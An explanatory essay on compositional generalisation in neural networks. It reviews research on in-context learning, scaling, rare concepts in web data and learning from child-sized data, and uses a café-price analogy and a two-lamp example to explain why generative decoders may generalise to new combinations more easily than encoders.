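With enough data, some kinds of generalisation may not be necessary. Linzen asks whether a model needs to handle new sentence structures if it has already seen practically every structure among billions of English sentences. This is a strong point for English, but such broad exposure also makes success harder to interpret. "Hedgehog" may count as new in object position in COGS, but a model trained on web text has almost certainly seen it there. Linzen cites results from Kim suggesting that broad training might even hurt when the words are truly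 new.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue. This ability, called in-context learning, does not change the network's weights. In a transformer, each prediction can depend on all the earlier words in the prompt, so the examples affect what the network computes as long as they remain there.

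Lake and Baroni's network could do this after practising on 100,000 invented languages. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents findings suggesting that ordinary language-model training provides similar practice, without anyone designing the episodes. This practice might come from texts such as a novel that introduces a character on its first page, or a manual that defines a term before using it in new sentences. To predict the later words well, a network has to work out from the earlier ones how the new name or term is used.

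This is part of a broader reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Fodor later called their kind of explanation the "only game in town", and Russin and colleagues answer that networks now offer other explanations. Today's networks share the basic design of those from the 1980s, and nobody builds variables or phrase structure into them. They still write complex grammatical sentences and working computer programs, which many people had thought impossible without compositional processing. The bias towards combining parts could come from the architecture, or from training that teaches a network how to learn.

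Russin and colleagues also describe a test by the philosopher Gareth Evans that can distinguish a speaker who knows a grammar from one who has memorised a table of sentences. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is tall", someone introduces a new name in a single sentence. Only the speaker who knows the grammar can then combine that name with the other nine predicates. Because language models can learn in context, they can now be given this test in a few lines of text.

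The reply weakens the claim that only a symbolic system can behave compositionally. It leaves open how the networks do it, and Russin and colleagues ask whether the models rely on "useful but imperfect heuristics". Linzen is more cautious about in-context learning. He thinks it is probably more like fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task, than like the word prediction the model was originally trained on. He also thinks networks do much better at their original task than at new ones.

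### A controlled test of scale

It is hard to know which combinations a network has already met in web data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, avoided this problem by constructing tasks from parts they controlled. Each part, or module, is a table of weights for a small neural network. To create a task, a program chooses a few modules, multiplies each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and adds them together. With three modules, the task is to compute:

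output = Ω × ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + z₃Θ₃) × input)

Here the Θs are the modules, the zs are their strengths, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all the tasks share. Even if we ignore the strengths, there are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16.

A second network, the student, received an input and a description of the task and had to produce the output. It was a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Nothing in its design corresponded to the modules.

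Redhardt and colleagues trained the student on some combinations and tested it on others. They varied the number of modules, how many each task combined, the share of tasks held out from training, and the student's width and depth. The student did better on unseen combinations when it trained on more tasks and, given enough data, when it was larger. The second result is more surprising, because a larger network has more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed for good performance grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The same patterns appeared in a second family of tasks, in which the student chose moves in a grid world whose rewards combined several preferences.

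The paper also proves that a student need not be enormous to perform every task. The number of units it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of tasks grows exponentially. The main difficulty in the proof is that the student has to multiply its input by the blended weights, and networks of this kind can only add, scale and cut off negative values. The solution uses the identity

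xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) ÷ 4

to turn multiplication into squaring, and then approximates the square with short straight lines. Ten equal pieces between 0 and 1 keep the error in a square to 0.0025 or less. This proves that a compact solution exists but, as Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, not that training will find it.

The form of the description made little difference to large students. With 16 modules in combinations of three, their R² (where 1 means perfect prediction) was 1.00 when the description was a written instruction and 0.97 when it was only sample inputs and outputs, which is much like in-context learning.

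The choice of training combinations mattered more. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only among themselves. A small network with two units, whose output is the sum of their values after ReLU, shows why. For a certain input, module A gives the units 3 and −3, so the output is 3. Module B gives them either 2 and −2 or −2 and 2, and the output is 2 either way. If training shows A and B only separately, the student cannot discover which version of B is right. When A and B occur together, the first version gives the units 5 and −5, for an output of 5, while the second gives them 1 and −1, for an output of 1. Students also did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

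Redhardt and colleagues then examined the students' internal activity. When a student succeeded on new combinations, a linear formula could recover from this activity which modules the task contained and how strong they were. When a student failed, the formula worked less well, even if the description had listed the modules. Four image generators also handled a type of prompt better when its parts were easier to recover. These results support the idea that networks combine parts well when they represent them separately, but a correlation can't show that the separate representation causes the success.

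An earlier version of the paper had the bolder title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the later "can lead" fits the evidence better. The tasks were synthetic, and the experimenters knew all the modules. Nobody has a complete list of the modules underlying photographs or ordinary text, so nobody can check whether data collected from the web meets the coverage conditions. Redhardt and colleagues also cite many studies in which larger models still did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones. *-CFQ* (2020), an earlier study of questions put to a database, found that new combinations remained difficult at every training set size, although more data kept helping.

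### Rare parts in unlabelled data

The number of possible combinations grows just as fast when the data needs no labels. Suppose one web image in 10,000 shows a penguin, one in 1,000 shows a desert, and the two are unrelated. A collection of 400 million images should contain about 40 penguins in deserts. If we add a third, unrelated thing that appears in one image in 1,000, the expected number falls to 0.04. Supporters of scale can reply that a network doesn't need examples of this combination if its training data contains each part often enough in other images, but that leaves open how often is enough.

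Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts, such as "tench" and "brushing teeth", from 27 standard tests and counted how often each occurred in five training collections. An occurrence counted if the concept was in the caption and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. They compared these counts with the performance of ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. The relationship was roughly:

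performance = a + b × log(number of training images with the concept)

Each tenfold increase in the number of images adds about the same amount to accuracy. If that amount is ten percentage points, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times as many images. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that "zero-shot" success largely depends on the concept having appeared in the training data.

The pattern persisted when the 50 million images most similar to the tests were removed from a training collection of 200 million. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare, and the same concepts tended to be rare in every collection, so merging web collections would not help much. Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. On this test,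 40 versions of CLIP scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes.

These results concern parts more than combinations. A model that has hardly ever seen a wormsnake will have trouble recognising one anywhere, but the results don't show whether a model that has learned to recognise wormsnakes well could recognise one in a shopping trolley. Rare things may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than rarity, such as a wormsnake's resemblance to other snakes. The gap was also smaller for better models. Among the high-capacity ones, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. Even so, the finding is consistent with the trouble that Redhardt and colleagues' student networks had with rare modules. A network can't recombine a part it has barely learned, and training on web data leaves many parts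 barely learned.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) go further in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, arguing that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise abstractions. For other fields, they propose writing down the abstractions first, for example as networks of linked facts, and using them to generate training data for small specialised models. A supporter of scale could answer that computers can also check answers most easily in mathematics and programming, so a model can practise there without limit. Either explanation would account for the success in those fields. The proposal also still relies on training data to teach a network how to combine things.

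### Learning from as little as a child hears

Children learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than large language models require, as Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) note in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. If people can generalise so well from so little data, the models may need huge datasets to make up for the lack of a good inductive bias.

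The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of this difference better training methods can remove. Its main track limits training data to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence, and a stricter track allows 10 million. The organisers reported that the winning entries in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, found that models could predict brain responses after training on about as much language as a child hears. Some human-like behaviour therefore doesn't require web-sized data, although neither result directly measures how well a model handles new combinations.

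Comparing children and language models by word count also leaves a lot out. A child can see and touch what people are talking about, and can ask questions. A language model usually has only the text, but that text is already divided into words, and the model can train on it many times. Children may also start with evolved biases, whereas a network usually starts with random weights.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network better starting weights. They began with a symbolic Bayesian model that defines artificial languages from a few building blocks and gives languages with shorter definitions a higher probability. One language, for example, consists of an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B. In each round of training, a copy of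 the network learns one of these languages from some of its strings and is tested on others. The test errors are used to adjust the original network's weights so that the next copy learns faster. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to learning concepts.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the specially prepared network on 56 languages that were new to it. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. The prepared network took at most two and a half minutes per language, and the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

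This speed made it possible to train the network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. With all the text, the preparation helped only slightly, lowering perplexity, a measure of how poorly the network predicts the next word, from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped a small network trained on only about 270,000 words more, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. In most tests, the prepared network also did better on long chains of phrases, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

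*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) denies that the network has acquired a prior. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing its prior against the data, but this network only starts from favourable weights, and its training on a new language stops after 6 to 15 passes through a small set of examples. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, the network fitted its examples more closely and did worse on new strings. They also object to the original score, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings in a language.

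One test used the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. After training on 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the frequent strings. It correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 As should end, but for longer strings it always predicted the end too early. Training on a hundred times as many examples raised the limit only to 45 As. A system that had learned the rule would have no such limit. Still, the network did go well beyond its examples. Under the process that generated them, only about one string in five million has more than 38 As, so an average over random strings would hardly reveal the failure.

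Goodale and colleagues find instead that the preparation gives the network reusable mechanisms, such as counters, and not a general preference for simple languages. Preparing a network on one formal language could help as much as using 5,000, if that language encouraged the network to develop a useful mechanism. If they are right, the choice of practice tasks can matter more than their number, and whoever chooses the tasks has to know which mechanisms the network will need.

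## How many combinations must be seen before the rest can be inferred

Supporters of generative models, symbols and broad data all expect a learner to infer unseen combinations from seen ones, but they disagree about how many it must see first. A model with the right rule of combination built in may need very few, while a network that has to discover the rule may need far more. The number also depends on how the parts combine.

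### From 19 prices to 100

Suppose a café offers ten breads and ten fillings, and sets the price of a sandwich by adding a price for the bread to a price for the filling. The menu lists only the totals. If cheese on white costs £4, cheese on rye £5 and ham on white £6, then ham on rye must cost £7, because rye adds £1 whatever the filling. A customer who knows the price of one filling on every bread, and of every filling on one bread, can work out all 100 prices. She needs to know only 19 of them, because one sandwich belongs to both groups.

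You can't work out from these 19 prices what the café charges for the bread alone, because if it charged £1 more for every bread and £1 less for every filling, the prices on the menu would stay the same. That is why 19 prices are enough to work out the rest of the menu, even though the café sets 20 separate amounts.

Which prices she knows also matters. Suppose she has seen five of the breads only with the five meat fillings, and the other five only with the five vegetable fillings. Even if she knew all 50 of these prices, she couldn't work out any of the other 50, because no sandwich she has seen connects the two groups. One price for a meat filling on any of the second five breads would let her work out the rest. Redhardt and colleagues' networks similarly failed when some modules appeared only in combination with each other. If she picks sandwiches at random, she will need more than 19,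 but 40 will connect every bread and filling about nine times in ten.

The saving is much greater with more choices. Six choices with ten options each give a million possible meals. As long as the prices add, she can work out the price of every meal from 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 prices, by starting with one meal and changing one choice at a time.

Now suppose the café takes £2 off ham on rye and changes nothing else. The other 99 prices still fit the original rule, so a customer who knows all of them will expect ham on rye to cost £7, and can learn of the discount only by seeing the price of that sandwich.

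Other discounts are easier to find. If a certain drink is cheaper with a certain side dish, the discount applies to every meal that includes both, so she can discover it from any one of them. The table below shows how many well-chosen meals she needs, depending on how many choices can affect one another at once.

| Choices that can affect one another | Prices needed, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| None (the prices simply add) | 55 |
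| Any two | 1,270 |
| Any three | 15,850 |
| Any four | 114,265 |
| Any five | 468,559 |
| All six (every meal can be special) | 1,000,000 |

The second figure is larger than the first because there are 15 pairs of choices, and each pair needs 9 × 9 further prices. A seventh choice would add 9 prices to the first line, 495 to the second and 9 million to the last. The number of prices needed therefore grows linearly when parts combine by a simple rule, and exponentially when every combination can have its own price.

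She can't tell from the first 55 prices which line applies, but she can test the simplest rule against more prices. If 100 more meals, picked at random, all cost what the rule predicts, she can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than 3% of meals, though she won't know which ones.

A system that only looks up stored cases has to store most of the possible cases, even when the rule is simple. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) analyses systems that store examples of how pairs of concepts combine and pass the most relevant examples to a language model whose weights never change. Such a system is right about every stored pair, but the analysis assumes a fixed ceiling on its accuracy for pairs it hasn't stored. Suppose the ceiling is 40%. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and the system must store at least 4,125 of them to be right 90% of the time. A supporter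 of in-context learning would dispute the ceiling, since a model that can infer the rule from the stored examples would not need the remaining pairs.

### Pictures with a known rule of combination

In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) proved that, for images, a suitable model can extend what it has learned to every new combination. They treat a picture as made in two stages. A separate function draws each object from a description of its position, shape, size and colour, and then a combination rule merges the drawings. In their main example, the rule places one simple shape, called a sprite, in front of another.

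Suppose a decoder reproduces every training picture perfectly. The theorem guarantees that it will also draw every new pairing correctly if:

- it uses the correct rule of combination
- each sprite appears in training in every form it will take later, though not in every pairing
- the pairings vary enough for every pixel of each sprite to be visible at some point
- the functions are smooth, and the decoder's separate drawings are correct for at least one training picture.

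The proof is simplest when the sprites don't hide each other and the picture is just the sum of the two drawings. Moving one sprite then changes the picture in the same way whatever the other sprite looks like, just as rye adds £1 to any filling. The condition about visible pixels is needed because sprites can hide each other. If the two sprites were always in nearly the same place, the front one would keep hiding part of the other, and no number of such pictures would show the hidden part.

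Wiedemer and colleagues then trained decoders on 100,000 pictures in which one sprite kept a standard form while the other varied, much like the 19 prices in one row and one column. A decoder with the two stages built in had an R² of 0.957 on pairings like those in training and 0.951 on all pairings. For an ordinary network of about the same size, R² fell from 0.948 to −0.500, which is worse than drawing the average picture every time. The ordinary network could draw all the pairings, because it reached 0.931 when its training pictures were sampled at random from all of them.

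Breaking the conditions lowered the score for all pairings in two cases. It fell to 0.895 when a range of positions was missing from training, and the decoder failed exactly at those positions. It fell to 0.589 when the two sprites stayed too close together. But a decoder that allowed for transparency reached 0.979, although its combination rule violated the condition about visible pixels. The conditions are therefore sufficient, but not all of them are necessary.

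These decoders had an easier task than recognising a scene, because they received a correct description of both sprites and only had to draw them. They also had the correct rule from the start. Wiedemer and colleagues say the rule is roughly known for objects in scenes and instruments in music, but that a learner would have to discover it for language. When the parts are also hidden, as in the problems analysed in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), the learner must first recover something equivalent to them from the data.

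### Tasks made of steps

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks that consist of T steps, with a choice of D operations at each step. There are D to the power T such tasks. According to their theorem, a learner can work out a new one from a few examples, with at most a 2% chance of error, after training on this many tasks chosen at random:

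D × ln(100 × D × T)

With ten operations at each of six steps, there are a million tasks, and 87 are enough.

So few tasks are enough because the training data include the result of every step, as if the café gave customers an itemised bill. Ten meals, each with a new option for every choice, would then reveal every price. Randomly chosen tasks overlap, so the learner needs more than ten, but with 87 tasks the chance that any operation goes unseen at any step is below 1%.

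The theorem assumes that the learner has unlimited examples of each training task, that it chooses from a finite list of candidate operations that includes the right ones, and that different operations produce clearly different results. Even then, it proves only that some learner could succeed, so Abedsoltan and colleagues tested whether transformers do.

In the main experiment, each task has a secret set of positions in a string of 15 zeros and ones. The answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The network is given solved examples in its prompt and has to answer for a new string. With seven secret positions there are 6,435 tasks, and after training on only 122 of them, the network was more than 95% accurate on the others. With three secret positions there are only 455 tasks, but about the same number of training tasks was enough.

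The network produced a running answer after each secret position. Without these intermediate answers, networks did only slightly better than chance, no matter how many tasks they trained on. This comparison used a smaller version with ten-digit strings and two secret positions.

A few hundred training tasks were also enough for more than 33 million sequences of additions and multiplications, and for about a million chains of translations, such as "butterfly" to "papillon" to "Schmetterling" and back to "papillon". As the translation chains got longer, they needed more training tasks than the theorem predicts, perhaps because mistakes accumulated from one step to the next.

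The results could be much worse when the training tasks were not a random sample. With ten-digit strings and three secret positions, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every task in which the second secret position was the fifth digit. That left 100 of the 120 tasks for training, more than the 81 random ones the theorem requires. Yet the network was only 45.6% accurate on the missing tasks, no better than guessing. When they instead removed every task that used both the fourth and the sixth digit, accuracy on the missing tasks was 96.2%.

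For a person, checking the fifth digit is the same operation at any step. The network had practised it at the first and third steps but couldn't do it at the second. The theorem counts an operation as a different part at each step, so checking the fifth digit at the second step was a part missing from training. Whether a new task contains only familiar parts therefore depends on which parts the learner can recognise as the same.

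*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) varied this kind of gap by degrees, using networks that applied sequences of functions to strings of letters. At the strongest setting, half the functions were 220 times as likely as the other half to be assigned to a given position in training, and the test reversed the odds. Accuracy fell steadily as the training and test positions diverged. Part of the fall came from the stronger settings having fewer distinct sequences, but an effect remained when the researchers controlled for this. When each function was a random letter substitution, missing pairs of neighbouring functions did less harm and affected accuracy only at the extreme. This fits the result with the fourth and sixth digits.

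Pruthi and colleagues also compared networks that learned from every intermediate result with networks that learned only from the final one. Six letter substitutions can be applied in 720 different orders. After training on 576 of them, the networks that had seen only final results got none of the other 144 right, while those that had seen every step were nearly perfect. The final results of 576 sequences probably contain enough information to work out all six substitutions, so the difficulty was in finding the rule.

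The networks trained on final results seemed to do much better with more ordinary functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to sequences of functions that look different but do the same thing. If the most common letter in a word is a vowel, for example, it makes no difference whether a program removes the consonants before or after picking the most common letter. In one set of tests, accuracy was 0.4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 78.2% when all of them did.

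The effect also appeared in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, when the researchers trained it to predict the output of computer programs. They chose nine programming problems with six solutions each. If the training data included four of a problem's solutions, the model usually became much better at predicting the output of the other two. It improved only slightly on problems with no solutions in training. The researchers could not control how these programs differed, so this evidence is weaker than that from the letter experiments. Still, a test can contain thousands of new sequences without requiring the network to compute anything new.

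### More images or more combinations

Photographs don't come with intermediate results, so a network has to infer the parts and the rule from the finished image. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* with a table much like the café's. Each of two factors, such as digit and colour, has n values, and each value appears in k training combinations. With ten digits, ten colours and k = 3, a network trains on 30 combinations and is tested on the other 70.

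The researchers made many images of each combination, varying other properties such as position and rotation. They then trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to name the value of each factor. To give the network the best chance, they kept the version that scored highest on the test itself.

Even so, with three values per factor and k = 2, the network was close to 100% accurate on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. For coloured digits, its accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 percentage points, to below the 33% it would get by guessing. This is probably because each colour had appeared with only two of the three digits, so a network that used colour to rule out a digit would rule out the correct one.

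Training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations did little to help. But this failure follows from the experiment's design. With k = 1, each digit always appeared in one colour, so the network could not learn from any number of these images whether to identify digits by shape or by colour.

Two other results are better evidence that variety matters more than quantity. With real photographs of objects and k = 2, more images of the same combinations again brought no improvement. Networks trained on 60,000 images of coloured digits reached 66.0% accuracy on new combinations when the images covered 40 of the 100 combinations, and 95.1% when they covered 80.

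*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that, as in recognition, the number of distinct combinations mattered more than the number of images for diffusion models, a common type of image generator. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports that robots following three-part instructions generally succeeded more often on new instructions that contained more pairs of parts seen in training. The study also used a set of 16 training tasks that covered every pair. For example, if each of the three parts has four options, there are 64 possible tasks, and 16 well-chosen ones include every pair exactly once.

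Uselis and his co-authors also examined the long list of numbers that a network uses to represent each image. In the networks that generalised well, this list was close to the sum of one list for the first factor and another for the second. The list for a red 7 was roughly a "red" list plus a "7" list, just as each sandwich price was the sum of two amounts. The researchers call this a linear structure.

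If a network already has a perfectly linear structure, and the lists for different values are sufficiently independent, then k = 2 is provably enough to recognise every other combination. For a 10 by 10 table this means 20 combinations. They form a closed loop through all the rows and columns, so any one of them is redundant, leaving 19, which agrees with the 19 prices.

The proof does not explain where the linear structure comes from. In the experiments, networks that saw fewer than 10% of the combinations couldn't reliably identify even the individual factors. Between 10% and 75%, the networks contained information about each factor, but not in a linear form. A strongly linear structure emerged only above about 75%, where accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% for most datasets. A network that already has the right structure needs only twenty combinations, but a network starting from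 nothing needed about 75 to develop that structure.

Supporters of broad data could reply that a network has to develop the structure only once, so if pretraining on web images provides it, each new table might need just two combinations per value. The researchers tested this with CLIP and with DINO, a family of networks trained on images without labels. When they used two combinations per value (k = 2) and assumed a linear structure, the best of these networks were more than 90% accurate on some factors, including colour and background, but often worse on shape. On real photographs, they identified colour almost perfectly and shape less well.

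When the researchers trained a small classifier on top of these networks, training on more combinations still improved accuracy on new ones. On a set of abstract shapes, the largest DINO model's accuracy on new combinations rose from 70% when the classifier was trained on a quarter of the combinations to 95% when it was trained on 93% of them. Pretraining reduced the number of combinations needed, but the classifier still needed more than two per value.

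Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) later argued in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that the structure is necessary as well as useful. "Orthogonal" means the lists for different factors are at right angles, so a change in one factor doesn't disturb the measurement of another. The argument starts from three requirements for good generalisation and assumes standard training, so it does not apply to every learner. They again found that pretrained networks have only part of this structure, and that networks with more of it did better on new combinations.

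A larger collection of web images is usually also more varied, so the choice between quantity and variety is rarely as clear as in these experiments. But variety grows slowly. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* includes a table of nouns and adjectives in LAION-400M, and most of its cells are empty even with 400 million images.

### When parts change each other

Some of those empty cells would be easy to fill. Being tiny changes a seat much as it changes an apple, so a learner that knows both nouns and has seen other tiny things can infer what a tiny seat looks like. "Melted" is harder because the effect of melting depends on the material, so someone who knows melted cheese and ordinary apples still can't say what a melted apple would look like. The number of combinations that must be seen in a real domain therefore depends on how often one part changes the effect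 of another.

Few domains are as simple as the price list, but sound and light come close. The sound waves from several instruments add in the air, and the light from two lamps adds on a wall. A photograph taken with both lamps on is nearly the sum of two photographs with one lamp each, as long as the camera doesn't adjust the brightness. But musicians listen to one another and change how they play, so the sound of an orchestra is not exactly the sum of what each musician would play alone.

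Occlusion is not additive, but a single rule covers it: at each point in the image, the nearest object is visible. A learner that knows this rule does not need examples of every pair of objects, but it does need examples varied enough to show all of each object. Contact is harder because objects can deform each other, as when a cushion sinks under a cat or a shirt takes the shape of its wearer. The laws of physics cover these cases, but a learner that doesn't know those laws may have to see many pairs before it can predict a new one. Brady and colleagues' proof about decoders allows for limited interaction of this kind.

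Idioms such as "kick the bucket" are more like the discounted sandwich, because you can't infer their meaning from the separate words. People have to learn idioms by hearing them, so an idiom that hardly anyone used would drop out of the language. Irregular verbs also tend to be common ones, such as "go" and "be". The exceptions in a language therefore occur mostly where data are plentiful, which favours systems trained on large amounts of text.

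In the physical world, a rare exception can persist without anyone having seen it, and it may be dangerous. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but together they produce a toxic gas. Someone who has only used them separately would not know this from experience. A chemist can predict the gas because the molecules react according to general rules. So an exception in a table of combinations may be predictable from a more detailed description of the parts, which is one reason to want a model of how things work instead of a longer list of examples. But that description has many more parts, so it is harder to learn and to search.

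In social situations, meaning can depend on many factors at once. "Well done" is praise for a child who has just tied her shoes and usually sarcasm for a waiter who has dropped a tray. If every combination of speaker, listener, event and tone had its own meaning, nobody could learn them all. People cope partly by working out what the speaker probably meant. This works in many situations they have never met, but it requires some understanding of other people's beliefs and aims. It helps little when a meaning is purely a local custom, such as a gesture that is friendly in one country and rude in another, so a visitor has to see the gesture used or have someone explain it.

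## Whether a system must be able to generate scenes in order to parse new ones

A learner that knows how parts combine can predict what a penguin in a desert would look like. To recognise one in a photograph, it has to work backwards from the pixels to the penguin and the desert. An encoder does this directly, whereas analysis by synthesis searches for a description from which a decoder would produce the image. The most successful vision systems rely on encoders and learn from web-sized collections of images, but children meet most things only a few times, mainly at home. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady and colleagues ask whether encoders are partly why these systems need so much data.

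They treat a scene as a set of slots, each a short list of numbers describing one object or the background. An unknown process, the generator, turns the slots into an image. Parsing the image means recovering the slots, although a program may list them in a different order or use different units.

Brady and colleagues count a method as generative only if it inverts its decoder on new images as well as training images, so having a decoder is not enough. Many programs train an encoder and a decoder together so that encoding a training image and then decoding the result gives back the image. This makes the encoder invert the decoder on training images, but does not ensure that it does so on new ones.

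### The condition on a decoder

Two lamps shining on a wall make a scene small enough to work out by hand. Suppose lamp A has brightness a, lamp B has brightness b, and the camera has three pixels. The first pixel receives light only from lamp A, the second only from lamp B, and the third from both:

f(a, b) = (a, b, a + b)

In every training photograph, at least one lamp is off. The learner has seen each lamp at brightness 1, but never both at once.

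Because light adds, turning up lamp A changes the picture by the same amount whatever the brightness of lamp B. In calculus, this means that the cross-derivatives between slots are zero:

∂²f ÷ ∂zₖ∂zₗ = 0 for any two different slots zₖ and zₗ

A decoder that follows this rule and reproduces the training photographs can produce only one picture of both lamps at brightness 1: the picture with only lamp A on, plus the picture with only lamp B on, minus the picture with both off. That is (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 2), by the same reasoning that gave the price of ham on rye.

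A designer can build in the rule by giving each slot its own network and adding the outputs, or can penalise the decoder during training whenever a cross-derivative is not zero. The penalty can cover combinations that have never occurred, because a decoder takes descriptions as its input. A program can supply the description "both lamps at brightness 1" and check the decoder's output without a photograph of that scene.

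Most scenes are not simple sums. If one slot describes a lamp's brightness and another describes how pale the wall is, the reflected light depends on their product, so turning up the lamp brightens a pale wall more than a dark one. Brady and colleagues allow for this by adding to the sum a polynomial, up to a fixed degree, that can multiply numbers from different slots. For the lamp and the wall, the cross-derivative is then constant rather than zero, and the cross-derivatives of the next order are zero. A designer can impose this rule on every combination too. According to Brady and colleagues, no one has proved for any larger class of generators that the familiar combinations determine the new ones.

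The guarantee assumes that the decoder already produces the familiar images from the right slots. It does not explain how a learner would find those slots.

### Why an encoder is harder to constrain

An encoder for the two lamps has to recover a and b from the three pixels. It could read a from the first pixel. But it would do equally well on the training photographs if it added the product of the first and second pixels to the first, because one of those two pixels is always zero in those photographs. When both lamps are at brightness 1, this second encoder gives 2 for lamp A instead of 1.

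A designer could prevent the mistake by forbidding encoders to multiply pixels together, but that would rule out correct encoders for other scenes. Suppose the first pixel were √a + b and the second were b. The decoder would still be a sum, but the correct formula for lamp A would be (first pixel − second pixel)², which includes a product of the two pixels when expanded. Both decoders therefore follow the same rule, even though their correct encoders have different forms.

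Correct encoders do have a rule of their own. Encoding a decoded image must give back the original description, so g(f(z)) = z, where g is the encoder. Differentiating this twice gives, for each number gₛ in the description:

(Df)ᵀ (D²gₛ) (Df) = −Σᵢ (∂gₛ/∂xᵢ) D²fᵢ

Here D stands for first derivatives, D² for second derivatives, and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. If the decoder is additive and each slot is a single number, every matrix on the right is zero off its diagonal, so the left side must be too. This is the encoder's version of the rule about cross-derivatives.

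But the left side contains Df, which describes how the image changes when the scene changes. A program can estimate Df for images like those in its training data. To check the rule on a penguin in a desert, it would need to estimate how pictures of penguins in deserts vary, but its training data contains no such pictures.

The program can't avoid the problem by imposing a rule on every possible grid of pixels. In the lamp example, the third pixel always equals the sum of the other two, so no scene produces (1, 1, 5), and a correct encoder can return anything for it. Brady and colleagues prove that when an image has far more pixels than its scene has hidden numbers, the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given point can take almost any values.

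The proof requires the number of pixel values to be at least the cube of the number of hidden numbers. The colour images in the experiments have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, enough for scenes with up to 53 hidden numbers. A less rigorous count of equations and unknowns suggests the result should hold for up to about 548.

Another of their proofs considers a family of encoders that includes a correct one for every additive decoder, and in which adding the outputs of any two members gives another member. In the simplest case, with as many pixels as hidden numbers, such a family can approximate every continuous function, so choosing it provides no useful inductive bias. For example, encoders that return (x₁ − x₂², x₂) and (−x₁ − x₂², −x₂) are each correct for some additive decoder, but their sum is (−2x₂², 0), which doesn't depend on the first pixel. Infinitely wide networks meet the condition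 about adding outputs, but networks of a fixed size generally don't. The paper has a weaker version of the result for images with more pixels than hidden numbers.

These proofs don't show that encoders must fail, since training could easily produce the encoder that just reads the first pixel. But the designer has no general way to guarantee in advance that it will.

*Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* first appeared in December 2025, and its abstract called it "generally infeasible" to enforce the necessary biases on encoders. The version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still makes this claim about explicit constraints, but its title is a question, and it concludes more cautiously that compositional generalisation "may be substantially easier" with a decoder. The cautious conclusion fits the proofs better, since a bias that nobody can impose might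 still emerge from training.

Brady and colleagues connect their result with an idea from research on causality. Objects and light cause images, and describing how causes produce effects is often simpler than inferring causes from effects. Kilbertus and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that generalisation is therefore usually easier in the causal direction. The lamp example fits this conjecture, because the physical rule is a plain sum in both versions, while the formula for inverting it changes.

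### Two ways to run the decoder backwards

The first method is gradient search, which starts from the encoder's guess and improves it. Suppose the new image is (1, 1, 2) and the encoder outputs lamp A at brightness 1 and lamp B off. The decoder turns this guess into (1, 0, 1). The program squares the difference at each pixel and adds the squares, which gives an error of 2.

It then calculates how the error would change if it adjusted each number slightly. Here the error falls fastest if b rises twice as much as a, so one small step gives a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, with an error of 0.56. Another gives a = 1.24 and b = 0.6, with an error of 0.24. Further steps bring both numbers to 1 and the error to zero. With real images, the search can stop at a description that no small change improves, so a good first guess matters.

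The searches in Brady and colleagues' experiments took several hundred steps and favoured slots that a classifier, trained on the familiar images, could label with confidence. This preference keeps the search close to familiar objects, but it also means the search is partly guided by labelled examples.

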